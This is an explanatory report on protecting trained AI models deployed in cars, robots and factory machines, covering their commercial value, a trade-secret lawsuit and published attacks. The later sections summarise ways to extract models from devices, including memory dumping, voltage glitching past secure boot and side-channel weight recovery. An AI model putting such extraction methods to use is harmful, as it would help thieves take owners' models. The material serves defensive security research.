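# Protecting Trained AI Models in Manufacturing, Robotics and Autonomous Driving

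## Trained models in cars, robots and factories

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, rather than on rules written by a person. Companies install these models in cars, robots and production machines, many of which belong to customers who open and repair them. Protecting a trained model means preventing those customers, or anyone else with access to the machine, from copying the model, running it without permission or altering it. It also includes ways to prove afterwards that someone has done any of these things.

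The learned numbers are called weights, and a model for a robot or a car can have billions of them. The architecture is the plan for how the program combines the weights with its input. Anyone who has both can run the model on any computer with enough memory, without the training data or help from the company that trained it. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in robots that run on large general-purpose models, also counts adapters among the learned parts. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fits a general model to one task, and it can be the only part a company trained itself.

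### Three models at work

In Audi's body shop, robots make about 2,000 welds on each car, and this throws off metal droplets that can injure workers or damage wiring. Eight cameras photograph the underside of the body, a model finds the droplets, and blue lights mark them for removal. According to Siemens, which supplies the computing platform, the line has 60 seconds per car and builds 1,000 cars a day, too many for people to search by eye. Audi reports that a robot arm at its Neckarsulm plant has since taken over grinding off the droplets.

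Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system that combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) signals, identifies what is around the car, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Separate software in the car then checks the path. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report for two European Union bodies, describes driving software in general as a collection of many smaller models for tasks such as reading signs or estimating speeds, some of them bought ready-trained from other firms.

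The third example is a robot policy, the model that decides a robot's movements. The newest kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's VLA model controlling a humanoid robot. When told to put a watering can into a bin on a low shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

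### From training data to the scrapyard

The model owner is the company that trained the model or holds the rights in it. In a factory it can be hard to say who that is, because several firms contribute. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection machine for plastic strips of liquid-filled vials. Bonfiglioli Engineering, an Italian machine builder, designed the model with the University of Ferrara. They photographed 782 strips repeatedly and cut the pictures into 2,815,200 small patches, all showing good product. The model learned from these to redraw a patch, and a defect shows up where the redrawn patch differs from the real one. The client supplied a test kit of good and defective strips and required the machine to do at least as well as its human inspectors. Confidentiality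 terms cover both the data and the code. The contract determines who owns the weights at the end of such a project.

Models in cars are trained on data from driving. Waymo's software flags poor driving in its fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives to train on, tests the new version in simulation and then releases it to the cars. *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars* (Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the supplier Bosch, presents this process as a loop in which more use brings more data, a better model and more customers. The people who use the product help to make the model, but this gives them no rights in it.

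During training, the weights are held on servers by the model owner, its employees and any cloud company whose machines it rents. Developers increasingly start from somebody else's model. In August 2026 NVIDIA, which supplies chips for robots and cars, released the driving model Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use, with a licence that lets anyone adapt and redistribute it. Its roughly 30 billion weights are public, so a carmaker that builds on it has only its own additions to protect.

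A model of that size must be shrunk to fit into a car, commonly by distillation or quantization. In distillation, engineers train a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Waymo's teachers are too big for its cars, so the cars run students. NVIDIA describes its Alpamayo models as teachers for the cloud, from which developers make compact students for the car's own computer. In quantization, engineers keep the same model but store each weight in fewer bits. A model's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight, so seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. According to *ActQuant* (2026), the Jetson Orin computers common in robots have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, which the model must share with everything else on board. In *LiteVLA-Edge* (2026), Williams, Gupta and colleagues ran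 a 4-bit robot model on such a computer, entirely offline, at about 150 milliseconds per decision. Factories also quantize smaller models. In *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026), going from 32 bits to 8 cut the space for a defect detector's weights by about 75 percent, with little loss of accuracy.

Someone who copied everything on a Waymo car's computer would get a smaller student model, but not the larger teacher model, which stays on the company's servers. But compression also makes the student easier to copy, since a model of a few gigabytes fits on a memory stick.

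Installing the model involves more companies. A machine builder such as Bonfiglioli puts the model into a computer on board the machine it sells. Carmakers and robot firms may use a contract manufacturer, a company that assembles products for another firm. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) announced a plant in Mesa, Arizona, with the manufacturer Magna, to fit thousands of Jaguar cars with Waymo's equipment. Waymo told Automotive Dive that Magna leases the building. After assembly, Waymo drives each car manually to check its hardware and software before it enters service. If the weights go onto the computer before assembly, the contract manufacturer holds a copy, which the model owner can avoid by loading them later.

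From then on the model is a deployed model, one that is installed and in use. The device holder is whoever physically has the machine and the model on it, such as a driver, a factory or a repair shop. Sometimes the device holder is also the model owner, as when Audi runs its own weld model in its plant or Waymo operates its own taxis. A privately owned car, however, can spend years in the garage of someone the model owner doesn't know.

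Each update sends new weights to every machine, over a network or with a technician, and creates another chance to copy or swap them. When a machine is scrapped or sold second-hand, as with a computer from a wrecked car, the weights are still on it unless someone erased them, and the buyer may never have signed an agreement with the model owner.

### Why the model sits in the machine

Much of this exposure would disappear if the model stayed on the owner's servers and the machine only sent it queries. Many models work that way, but for machines that move, the main obstacle is time. A robot keeps moving while it waits for an answer, and the object it is handling may have rolled away by then. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLA models of 0.45 to 8 billion weights on robot-class computers. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, one call to the model took between 77 milliseconds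 and 6.3 seconds before any optional speed-ups. A slow call can be acceptable if it returns many movements at once. The standard simulator in the test carries out one movement every 50 milliseconds, so a model keeps pace if its call time divided by the number of movements is below 50 milliseconds. The fastest model returned 30 movements per call, or 2.6 milliseconds each, while the slowest returned 8, at nearly 800 milliseconds each. Only 10 of the 19 set-ups kept pace.

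A large server could probably do the computing faster than the robot, but Xu and colleagues give patchy wireless links and camera images too private to send away as reasons to keep it on board. The same reasoning applies in a car and in the vial machine, which has 500 milliseconds between one set of pictures and the next. Stropeni, Genilotti and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge*, also cite speed and privacy as reasons to move factory inspection off the cloud, and they cut the memory that one inspection method needs by 79 percent to fit it on small hardware.

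Many plants also keep their control networks separate from the internet so that online intruders cannot reach the machines. Engineers call the equipment on these networks operational technology. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-published with eight other security agencies, covers adding AI to such equipment. A model that needs an outside server is a poor fit for these networks, but it does not have to run on the individual machine. Audi is moving its weld inspection to its own production cloud, which has already replaced more than 1,000 industrial PCs elsewhere in its plants.

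Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans robot tasks lasting several minutes, through its online service, Google AI Studio. It built a separate model for controlling movement, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, to run on the robot without a network connection.

A customer who reaches a model through a server has black-box access, meaning they see only what they put in and what comes out. The owner can count their queries, cut them off or withdraw the model overnight. Someone who holds a device containing the model can query it all day unobserved, and can also try to gain white-box access, which means seeing the architecture and weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and calls anything between black-box and white-box "gray-box". *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model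 theft from phones and other small devices, uses "white-box" as soon as the attacker has the readable model. That looser sense is the practical one for a car or a robot.

### Four aims of protection

When a company says that it protects its model, it may mean any of four things.

A model's owner may want to keep its weights secret. Model extraction means obtaining the weights, or a working imitation of the model, without the owner's permission. An attacker may read the weights from memory, rebuild the model from its answers, or use a side channel, an unintended physical signal such as power use or radio emission that reveals what a chip computes. Attackers can also use fault injection, which means briefly disturbing a chip so that it makes an error, such as skipping a security check. A common defence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory the rest of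 the system cannot read. In law, a trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

Preventing unlicensed use is a separate aim, because someone can run a copied model without reading it. If every machine in a series holds the same key, someone can copy one machine's entire encrypted memory to another, and the model will run there. Owners therefore try to tie a model to one machine, for example with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose responses to test signals vary from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing differences.

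Preventing tampering means making sure that the machine runs the model its maker approved, with no weight changed. Secure boot helps by starting the machine from code fixed in the chip and checking each piece of software before running it. Tampering is different from adversarial examples, though people often confuse the two. Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered so that the model misreads them. Dede and colleagues mention stickers that keep a car from recognising a stop sign. The stickers don't change the model's weights, so a check for tampering does not detect them.

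The last aim is to prove that a copy was made, usually for a court or a negotiation. A watermark is a hidden feature that the owner adds to the model to recognise copies later. A fingerprint is a feature the model already has that the owner can use for the same purpose.

Suppose the builder of a vial-inspection machine adds a digital signature to the model file, a code that only the builder can produce and that the machine verifies at every start. If a worker swaps in a more lenient model to get bad vials past inspection, the machine will reject it. The signature does not keep the model secret, since anyone who opens the computer can still read the file. It also does not prevent unlicensed use, because the signed file will run on a second machine of the same type. The signature is weak proof of theft because it identifies only an untouched copy. A thief with other hardware can delete it and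 retrain the model slightly, so that the file no longer matches the original.

Even a single aim, such as keeping a model secret, can take several measures. Nayan and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who is protecting a model, and Alice, who is trying to get it. When Bob encrypts the model, Alice waits until the app has to decrypt it in memory. When he moves it into a trusted execution environment (TEE), she listens to the traffic going in and out. When he scrambles the traffic, she trains an imitation on the model's answers.

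The most important aim depends on the company. A carmaker that used Alpamayo unchanged would have no secret to keep but would still need to be sure that nobody had altered the copy in the car. Audi has little reason to fear unlicensed use inside its own plants. Secrecy matters more to it because its newer process-monitoring system, ProcessGuardAIn, contains what the company describes as decades of expert knowledge, together with data from its plants.

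## What these models are worth, and for how long

Protecting a model costs money, can slow the machine down and makes it harder to swap a broken part. The usual argument for doing it anyway is that a trained model condenses expensive data and know-how, that a rival who copies the model gets much of that value, and that the value lasts long enough to repay the cost of protection. A model can easily meet one of these conditions but not another.

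### What goes into a model

In November 2024 Cheng Lu, the chief executive of TuSimple, told a Texas court that his company had spent about $1.4 billion on developing self-driving technology. Bot Auto, the younger truck company that TuSimple was suing, cites the figure in its *Brief of Appellee* (2025). Lu listed patents, source code, software tools and data among the results of that spending, so the figure covers a whole development programme and not only the trained models. He gave it when explaining why his company had gone to court, so he had an incentive to estimate high.

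Labelling was one of the big expenses. TuSimple's software used convolutional neural networks, models that learn to recognise patterns in the pixels of an image. To train them, the company filmed roads from a vehicle, and people then drew a rectangle around each car or person in each image. Camera images and lidar data needed separate networks, so TuSimple had several and repeated the collecting and labelling for each. According to Bot Auto, another 100 to 200 employees worked on the underlying software platform for more than a year.

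One costly ingredient of a robot model is demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, often with a person guiding it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* that the provider of a commercial robot model usually starts from a general base model and adapts it with its own demonstrations and with data from the customer's tasks. The base model can learn from pictures and text on the web, but someone has to record the customer's particular robot handling the customer's particular parts.

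Examples of defects can be hard to get in factory inspection because a well-run line produces few of them. The makers of the vial-inspection machine needed them only for testing, and the client supplied them. A competitor could photograph good vials of its own but would find it harder to collect real defects.

A factory model can also contain know-how that nobody wrote down. Suppose a plant trains a model to set the current for a welding robot, using records of the metal's thickness, the current an experienced operator chose and whether the weld held. After thousands of records, the model sets the current much as the operators did, including adjustments they made by habit and might struggle to explain. Someone with a copy can then enter one thickness after another and record the currents it gives, without meeting the operators. Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based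 Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, note that industrial companies invest a lot of time and money in models for quality and automation, and that these models increasingly hold their core intellectual property.

### What a copy lacks

A copied model is worth only what it saves a rival, which is the cost of getting an equally good model some other way minus the cost of making the copy run in the rival's own product. The amount the owner spent on the model is a poor guide to that value.

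Adapting a model to different hardware can take considerable work. Bot Auto's trucks have lidars with more than three times the resolution of TuSimple's, in a different arrangement, and the trucks are different makes with different steering and brakes. Even the fix for a specific problem may not transfer. A truck whose sensors are badly placed for seeing low objects can miss a small animal at the roadside, and the remedy depends on where the sensors are. Bot Auto made these points while defending itself against a charge of copying, but they are plausible for other machines too. The vial model learned from pictures taken with one set of cameras and lights, and it would probably flag good vials as defective under other lights.

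Someone who copies a driving model also needs the calibration data, meaning the measured position and angle of each sensor. The copy stops improving on the day of the theft, while the owner's fleet keeps collecting data for the next version. A company that wants to put the copied model on the road must also show that its own vehicle is safe with it. Someone who copied Waymo's weights would not get its simulation test results or the separate software that checks each planned path.

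Copiers can make money without building a competing car, though. Lekkala and colleagues warn that thieves could sell access to a stolen model as a cheap service. A copy can also be valuable to people who have no product, because it may help them plan an attack on vehicles that use the original.

### Copying the whole machine

In a factory, an attacker can avoid the problem of fit by copying the whole machine. Dorfmeister and colleagues describe an attacker who rebuilds a production machine's hardware and then transfers the original's software and models to the copy. If the cameras are the same and sit in the same places, the weights should work as they did in the original. Most of the effort goes into the hardware, and the attacker does not need to know anything about the model. The copy gets no updates from the maker, but that may hardly matter if it does one unchanging job for years.

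Dorfmeister and colleagues cite an estimate that product and brand piracy costs Germany 6.4 billion euros a year. The figure comes from the 2022 survey by VDMA, the German association of machine and plant builders, and covers only that industry. A newer edition, VDMA's *Industrial Security und Produktpiraterie* (2024), puts the loss at 4.1 billion euros for 2023. The average affected company lost the equivalent of 3.5 percent of its annual revenue.

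The share of companies reporting piracy also fell, from 72 to 46 percent, but some of that drop may come from a change in who took part. The 2024 survey included questions on cyber security for the first time, and VDMA suspects that these attracted companies with no piracy problem. The sample was also small, with 41 of the 90 companies that answered the question reporting piracy.

Neither total measures the theft of models. VDMA counts any unlawful imitation, such as a machine that infringes a patent or misleads buyers about who made it. Pirates most often copy components and a product's outward design, although VDMA also found a clear rise in copied digital services. Break-ins aimed at business secrets are separate from such imitation. Fraunhofer AISEC, the research institute that compiled the survey, considers their cost difficult to estimate because of the secrecy around them (*VDMA survey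 “Industrial security and product piracy 2024”*).

In the survey, 58 percent of companies named direct competitors as the copiers, while only 6 percent named customers, down from 26 percent in 2022. A machine builder therefore seems to have less to fear from the factory that uses its machine than from a competitor who gets hold of one.

### Models that anyone can download

NVIDIA gives away Alpamayo, and other developers have given away robot models, which is odd if a copied model is so valuable to rivals.

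Part of the explanation is that the money often comes from a different version of the model than the published one. Liu and colleagues observe that research groups often release their robot models, while the versions in commercial use are usually private derivatives. A commercial version has extra training on private data, and it may also be larger or run on more powerful computers. NVIDIA has another reason to publish, because it sells the chips on which such models run and can profit when other companies build on Alpamayo.

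Open releases still reduce what a thief can gain. Suppose a company could bring a free robot model up to a competitor's standard with three months of demonstrations. Stealing the competitor's model would then save the company about three months, however many years the competitor had spent developing it. The next free model might cut the saving to one month. The welding model from the earlier example is safer from this loss of value, because a general robot model has not learned from that plant's operators.

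### How quickly the value fades

A copy that is valuable today may lose its value before a protection scheme has paid for itself. Suppose a copy would cost the owner 50,000 euros a month in lost sales, and a scheme costing 300,000 euros cuts the chance of a copy appearing from 30 to 10 percent. On average the scheme saves 20 percent of 50,000 euros, or 10,000 euros a month, so it takes 30 months to pay for itself. If a better model makes the copy worthless after one year, the scheme has saved an average of 120,000 euros, which is 180,000 euros less than it cost.

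This kind of ageing was one of the issues in *CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, the lawsuit in which Lu testified. Xiaodi Hou co-founded TuSimple in 2015 and led the technical work behind a 2018 demonstration of a self-driving truck travelling between freight hubs. TuSimple dismissed him in October 2022 and closed its American operations in June 2023. That summer Hou started Bot Auto with 10 to 20 employees. TuSimple has since moved into animation and video games and renamed itself CreateAI. It sued Bot Auto in October 2024, arguing that the new company could not have progressed so far so quickly without TuSimple's trade secrets.

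CreateAI claimed secrets in its sensors, perception, decision-making and safety technology, according to Transport Topics' *Former TuSimple CEO Hou Scores Legal Victory Against Company*. It asked for a temporary injunction to restrain Bot Auto until the trial. Judge Sofia Adrogué refused in December 2024, and on 15 September 2026 the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals upheld her decision.

The claimed secrets included CreateAI's detailed system for categorising and labelling road images. Bot Auto had little need for one, because it used a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Hou says the model trains largely on unlabelled pictures. The training software hides one image in a sequence, the model predicts it, and the software adjusts the model according to how accurate the prediction was. A single network also takes in data from every type of sensor, whereas TuSimple had needed several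 networks.

CreateAI pointed out that it and Bot Auto both sorted things into "red" and "green" classes. Brown's *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (2026) explains that the court did not accept this as a sign of copying, because CreateAI's full system was far more extensive. According to the legal blog 600 Commerce, the judges also pointed to evidence that Bot Auto's transformer had "no use for data conventions developed by CreateAI". The labelling system could therefore lose its value to this competitor without being leaked.

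Some of TuSimple's other spending had also lost value. Bot Auto told the court that eight employees had built its software platform in four months, using open-source tools that were not available when TuSimple began. That is 32 person-months, whereas TuSimple's platform would have taken at least 1,200 if 100 people spent a year on it.

Brown cautions that the ruling does not make obsolescence a general defence. The appeal judges only had to decide whether Adrogué had abused her discretion on the preliminary evidence before her. They also had grounds other than obsolescence. CreateAI had shown investors the types and exact positions of its sensors in 2022, so the judges thought the sensor array might be "no more secret than side-view mirrors". They held that having backup systems is not in itself a trade secret, and also found that the two companies' steering requirements differed.

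They also questioned whether CreateAI faced any harm that a royalty payment could not remedy. By then the company no longer did business in the United States. Its lawyer had conceded at the October 2025 hearing that there was no "smoking gun", only circumstantial evidence (Shrake, 2025, *Traveling Oral Arguments*).

The evidence on obsolescence was also rather one-sided. Hou, who had a great deal to lose, testified that his old company's technology was useless to him. CreateAI's only witness was Lu, who came from finance and had never written any of the company's code. A technical expert might have challenged Hou's claim more effectively. Bot Auto's brief dates the public arrival of the transformer to late 2022, but researchers at Google published the design in 2017. The choice of network also doesn't determine whether labels are needed. Convolutional networks can learn from unlabelled images,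 and engineers often give a transformer some labelled images after its first round of training.

Stolen weights, unlike a labelling method, would have let a rival with suitable trucks and sensors run TuSimple's old networks as they were, whatever type of network it wanted for its next model. The copy would have driven about as well as TuSimple's trucks did at the time. It is doubtful that anyone would have paid much for it, since according to Bot Auto, CreateAI had tried to license its driving technology and had not succeeded as of April 2025.

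A model in a production machine can keep its value much longer. The vial model remains useful as long as the line makes the same strips in front of the same cameras, even if better types of network appear elsewhere. The 30 months in the example are not a long time for such a machine. Protection can also outlast the model it was bought for, because a chip that keeps its memory secret can protect every later update. The 300,000 euros may then cover a series of models that would each have been too short-lived to justify the expense.

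## How a model can be read out of a device

Protection inside a machine has to withstand the device holder, who is harder to stop than an intruder from the internet. A device holder can put the computer on a workbench, work on it for months, start again after every failure and ruin a few units along the way. If they bought the machine, they have the right to possess it, though a contract or the law may still forbid copying what is inside. Companies in VDMA's survey mostly blamed competitors for piracy and seldom customers, but a competitor can become a device holder by buying one machine.

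Attackers can also buy a second unit to practise on. Researchers who attack chips often start with an identical chip that they control, because they know the secret it holds and can check whether a method finds it.

In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) list autonomous vehicles, drones and smart cameras among the exposed devices. Anyone who has one can hold a probe to it, and the model's owner will have trouble noticing. Many of these devices have little protection against tampering because their makers have to keep costs down.

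### Cars, factory machines and robots

| | Privately owned car | Factory machine | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open it | Driver, repair shop, scrapyard, any buyer of a used computer | The plant's technicians and the builder's service staff | The customer's staff, or anyone who buys one |
| How long it serves | Often more than ten years | Often longer than a car | Unclear for the newest kinds, which have not been on the market long |
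| Whether it is online | Usually, but the holder can disconnect it | Often not | Often, though the model can run without a connection |
| How many units could share a key | A whole series, perhaps hundreds of thousands | A few, up to some hundreds | Somewhere in between |
| What one break yields | The driving model of every car on the same version | A model for one product on one type of line | A general robot model, perhaps with one customer's adapter |

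These are typical cases, and the entries on service life and numbers are rough. A Waymo taxi fits none of the columns because Waymo keeps its cars, so an outsider would have to steal one or find a wreck.

The model owner can send a repaired program or withdraw a key over the internet. Both take much longer in a plant that keeps its machines offline. Even with a connection, the owner cannot get back weights that somebody has already copied.

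All cars on the same version run the same weights, so whoever reads them out of one car has the model for all of them, even if every car has its own key. A shared key makes a difference at the next update, because the thief can use it to decrypt the new file without breaking into a car again. If each car has its own key, the thief must keep a compromised car in service and hope that it still receives updates.

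### Copying the file

The easiest way is to copy the file that contains the model. If the maker did not encrypt it, anyone who connects the machine's storage drive to another computer can read it. They may also be able to copy the model without the machine, either from the backup a plant keeps of the drive so it can replace a broken computer quickly, or from an update that the maker sends out as an ordinary file with the new weights in it.

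Speakers presenting a model-protection product at EclipseCon, a conference for software developers, described a hypothetical industrial park where hundreds of devices run a model. They asked what would stop someone from taking a device apart. The thief could then run the model with the same well-known software that the company uses.

The best numbers come from phones, because researchers can download apps in bulk and inspect them. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models in them, about 3,000 of them distinct. They could copy 48.81 percent of all the models, and 33.83 percent of the distinct ones, in readable form. That share kept rising over the four years, although tools for encrypting models were available. Nayan and colleagues suspect that developers didn't use these tools because most worked with only one vendor's products or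 one type of model file.

The share for cars and production machines could be quite different. A carmaker has a security department, while a small machine builder may have nobody who thinks about protecting models.

A thief can't always use a copied model file straight away. They have to work out what input the model takes and what its outputs mean, usually by studying the software around it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a tool called DeMistify that does this automatically for phone apps and made 92.6 percent of 244 models reusable.

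Some companies compile their models, translating them into machine code for a particular chip. They do this mainly for speed, but it also means the device holds no ordinary model file to copy. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reversed the translation, using a large language model to identify what each piece of code does. They tested 96 compiled versions of 12 common networks. From the 88 versions without quantization, they rebuilt models nearly identical to the originals. From the 8 quantized versions, they rebuilt models that behaved similarly and whose top answer was correct 72 percent of the time on average. The quantized result is more relevant to cars and robots, where makers often quantize models, though eight is a small sample. The attack requires no prior knowledge of the network, but it assumes the attacker can copy the compiled program and watch it run.

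### Reading memory while the model runs

Encrypting the file prevents simple copying, but a processor normally needs unencrypted weights to calculate, so the machine first decrypts them into its working memory. Someone who controls the operating system can look for them there. Nayan and colleagues describe an earlier tool, ModelXtractor, whose developers recovered models from memory even when an app used three layers of encryption.

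Nayan and colleagues found only 27 distinct encrypted models in formats that the tool supports. They tried the tool on 10 of these, chosen at random, and did not get a complete, useful model from any of them. Some apps blocked the tool. Others never started the model because they first required a phone number from a certain country or a local bank account. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, likewise conclude that many published attacks on phone models rely on strong assumptions about the device.

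Most of these obstacles would not exist in a car or a robot. A driving model runs whenever the car drives itself, and nobody needs a bank account to start it. One difficulty would remain, because ModelXtractor finds a model by searching memory for labels that belong to common file formats, and a maker's own format would not contain them. An attacker would have to study that format first, but someone who holds the device has time to do so.

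An attacker can also intercept the weights as they move between two parts of the machine. In some computers, such as industrial PCs with a plug-in graphics card, the main processor sends the weights over a connection on the circuit board to the graphics processor, which does most of the model's arithmetic. In the Hermes attack, which Nayan and colleagues summarise, researchers recorded the unencrypted traffic on this kind of connection and rebuilt the whole model, with the same architecture and weights. NVIDIA's Jetson computers combine both processors in one chip, so this traffic stays inside the chip, but the weights still travel to and from separate memory chips.

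### Getting past secure boot

An attacker usually has to run their own software on a machine to search its memory, and secure boot is meant to prevent that. Its checks begin with code fixed in the chip, which nobody can rewrite. Fault injection can bypass the checks without changing that code. A chip works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and clock speed, and a very short disturbance can make it miscalculate or skip an instruction. If that instruction is meant to reject unapproved software, the chip continues as though the software had passed.

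Smart card makers were already defending against this kind of attack around 2000, but carmakers and their suppliers have been slower. In 2018, researchers from the security company Riscure and VU University Amsterdam used voltage faults to extract software from secured control units in cars.

The best-documented case involving a chip for driving models comes from the Technical University of Berlin. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) examined the Nvidia Tegra X2, which is used in Tesla's Autopilot and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. Hackers had already used voltage glitching to defeat its predecessor in the Nintendo Switch games console, and the team wanted to know whether the X2 was vulnerable too. They worked on a Jetson TX2, a developer board with the same chip, using cheap equipment that anyone can buy.

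The readable part of the start-up code contained a loader that Nvidia uses for testing. It runs any program it receives, with the highest privileges and without checking who wrote it. Permanent settings disable the loader in the chips Nvidia sells. The team switched it back on by disturbing the supply voltage at the moment the chip checked those settings. Their automated search for the right moment took about eight hours. After that, the attack worked reliably within ten seconds.

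The team obtained the protected start-up code and the keys the chip uses to decrypt the next stage. They did not extract a model or test a car. According to Bittner and colleagues, an attacker could use these results to decrypt the software that an equipment maker adds in later stages. Whether that would expose the weights depends on how the maker stores them. In the Mercedes-Benz system, the software runs a screen and does not steer the car. Tesla has since replaced the chip with computers of its own design and encrypts the weights on them.

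A single key may cover every device that an equipment maker builds with Nvidia's X2 chip, according to the same study. Nvidia appears to have built in a feature for equipment makers that don't trust the factory that writes their secrets into the chips. It lets them encrypt those secrets beforehand, so that only the chip can decrypt them. Nvidia can assign 63 keys, one per equipment maker, and nobody can change them after production. No official document describes the feature for the X2, and Bittner and colleagues pieced it together from a patent, published software and leaked code for an earlier chip.

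Nvidia repeated the experiments and confirmed that fault injection affects this chip and earlier ones. It said that all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. A software update cannot easily fix the affected chips, so Nvidia suggested covering the sensitive parts of the circuit board with tough resin or fixed metal shields. Bittner and colleagues reply that someone who wants to break only one device could move the chip to their own board. This objection is especially serious for models because a thief needs only one readable copy.

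Attackers can also cause faults in the model's own calculations and learn about its weights from the errors. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study that recovered the exact weights of a network's last layer this way.

### Listening to the chip

An attacker can use side channels without putting any software on the machine. A chip's power use and radio emissions depend slightly on the numbers it is handling. Suppose the attacker knows that an input is 2. If the weight is 3, the product is 6, which is 110 in binary and has two 1s. If the weight is 4, the product is 8, which is 1000 in binary and has a single 1. The resulting difference in power is tiny, and the chip's other activity obscures it. But over many runs with different known inputs, predictions based on the right weight will match the measurements better than predictions based on a wrong one.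 The attacker then repeats the process for the next weight.

Researchers developed this method to find secret encryption keys, which are short. A model has millions or billions of weights, and most published attacks recover only a few of them or none.

The architecture is easier to get, because different kinds of layer leave different patterns in the signal. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) describes an experiment in extracting it from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. The researchers had slowed its graphics cores to 76 MHz, although they can run at 920 MHz. TPUXtract, a 2025 attack that *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) cites, recovers the settings of a network's layers from Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator chip for small devices. A thief who recovers the architecture still has to train the network.

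Researchers have also recovered weights from simple chips. *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, describes an attack on small networks running on microcontrollers, the processors found in watches and household devices. The attack recovers the layers, the number of artificial neurons in each and the weights. Fillo and colleagues tried to recover weights exactly on a similar processor. Using 171 measurements per attempt, they recovered one of their network's 67 weights, correct to all 32 bits, in 99 percent of attempts. They had prepared with 50,000 measurements for which they already knew the weight's value. These came from the same board that they then attacked, whereas a thief would have to practise on a different one.

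The computers in robots and cars are much harder targets, since they carry out many calculations at once and the signals overlap. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to extract weights from the graphics processor in such a computer. They assumed that the attacker already knows the network's architecture. From ten days of measurements on a Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters in the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network. From a day of measurements on the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters, all from one layer.

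After this preparation, each weight took five or six minutes of computing. At six minutes per weight, a network with five million weights, roughly the size of EfficientNet-B0, would take one computer 57 years. A robot model with seven billion weights would take about 80,000 years. Many computers can share the work, and Horvath and colleagues think that a well-funded company or a state could afford to extract a whole network of the smaller size. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but this does not help a company that is worried about the buyer of the device extracting the model.

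### Why a whole model is so hard to recover

Three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers later worked on *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which is much more doubtful about extracting whole models. It points out that the *BarraCUDA* network had random weights, not trained ones. The *BarraCUDA* team also used the correct values of all previous weights when looking for the next one, whereas a real attacker has only their own earlier results, including any mistakes.

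Qaiss and colleagues simulated the measurements so that they could choose the amount of noise. When they recreated the *BarraCUDA* conditions, they recovered 85.76 percent of the first layer's weights exactly. They then switched to a trained network and let mistakes carry forward, keeping the same noise and 12.24 million measurements. With these changes, they exactly recovered 33.9 percent of the weights in the first layer and 1.74 percent in the second.

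Even without noise, the number of measurements rose steeply with depth. Making a copy about as accurate as the original took 5,000 measurements for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an eleven-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. Recovering an encryption key, by comparison, took fewer than ten. Batina and colleagues had expected the effort to grow only in proportion to network size, which may hold for the small networks they describe but not for deep ones.

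A network condenses its input as it goes. Many different pictures of a car end up as "car", so the numbers in the later layers vary less. This makes the weights there harder to recover, because the attacker needs variation to tell one candidate weight from another. Rounding also makes weights harder to recover. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss and colleagues studied, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. If the running total is 8 and the chip adds either 0.002 or 0.003, the result rounds back to 8, so no measurement of the total can show which of the two it added.

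A thief may not need the exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that a copy with similar accuracy takes far fewer measurements than a perfect one, but they still failed at the first layer once the noise was realistic. They know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from a device of this kind. Mohammadi and colleagues, however, credit the NNLeak attack with extracting full models from AI accelerators, so whether full recovery has been achieved depends partly on what counts as realistic.

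The evidence also has a gap that matters for cars and robots. Qaiss and colleagues tested 16-bit numbers with a fractional part, and they concede that whole-number weights, which quantized models often use, might be easier to recover. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and whole-number sums don't have the rounding problem. However, in the deeper layers of the *BarraCUDA* network, each intermediate result depended on four such weights, so an attacker would have more than four billion combinations to try.

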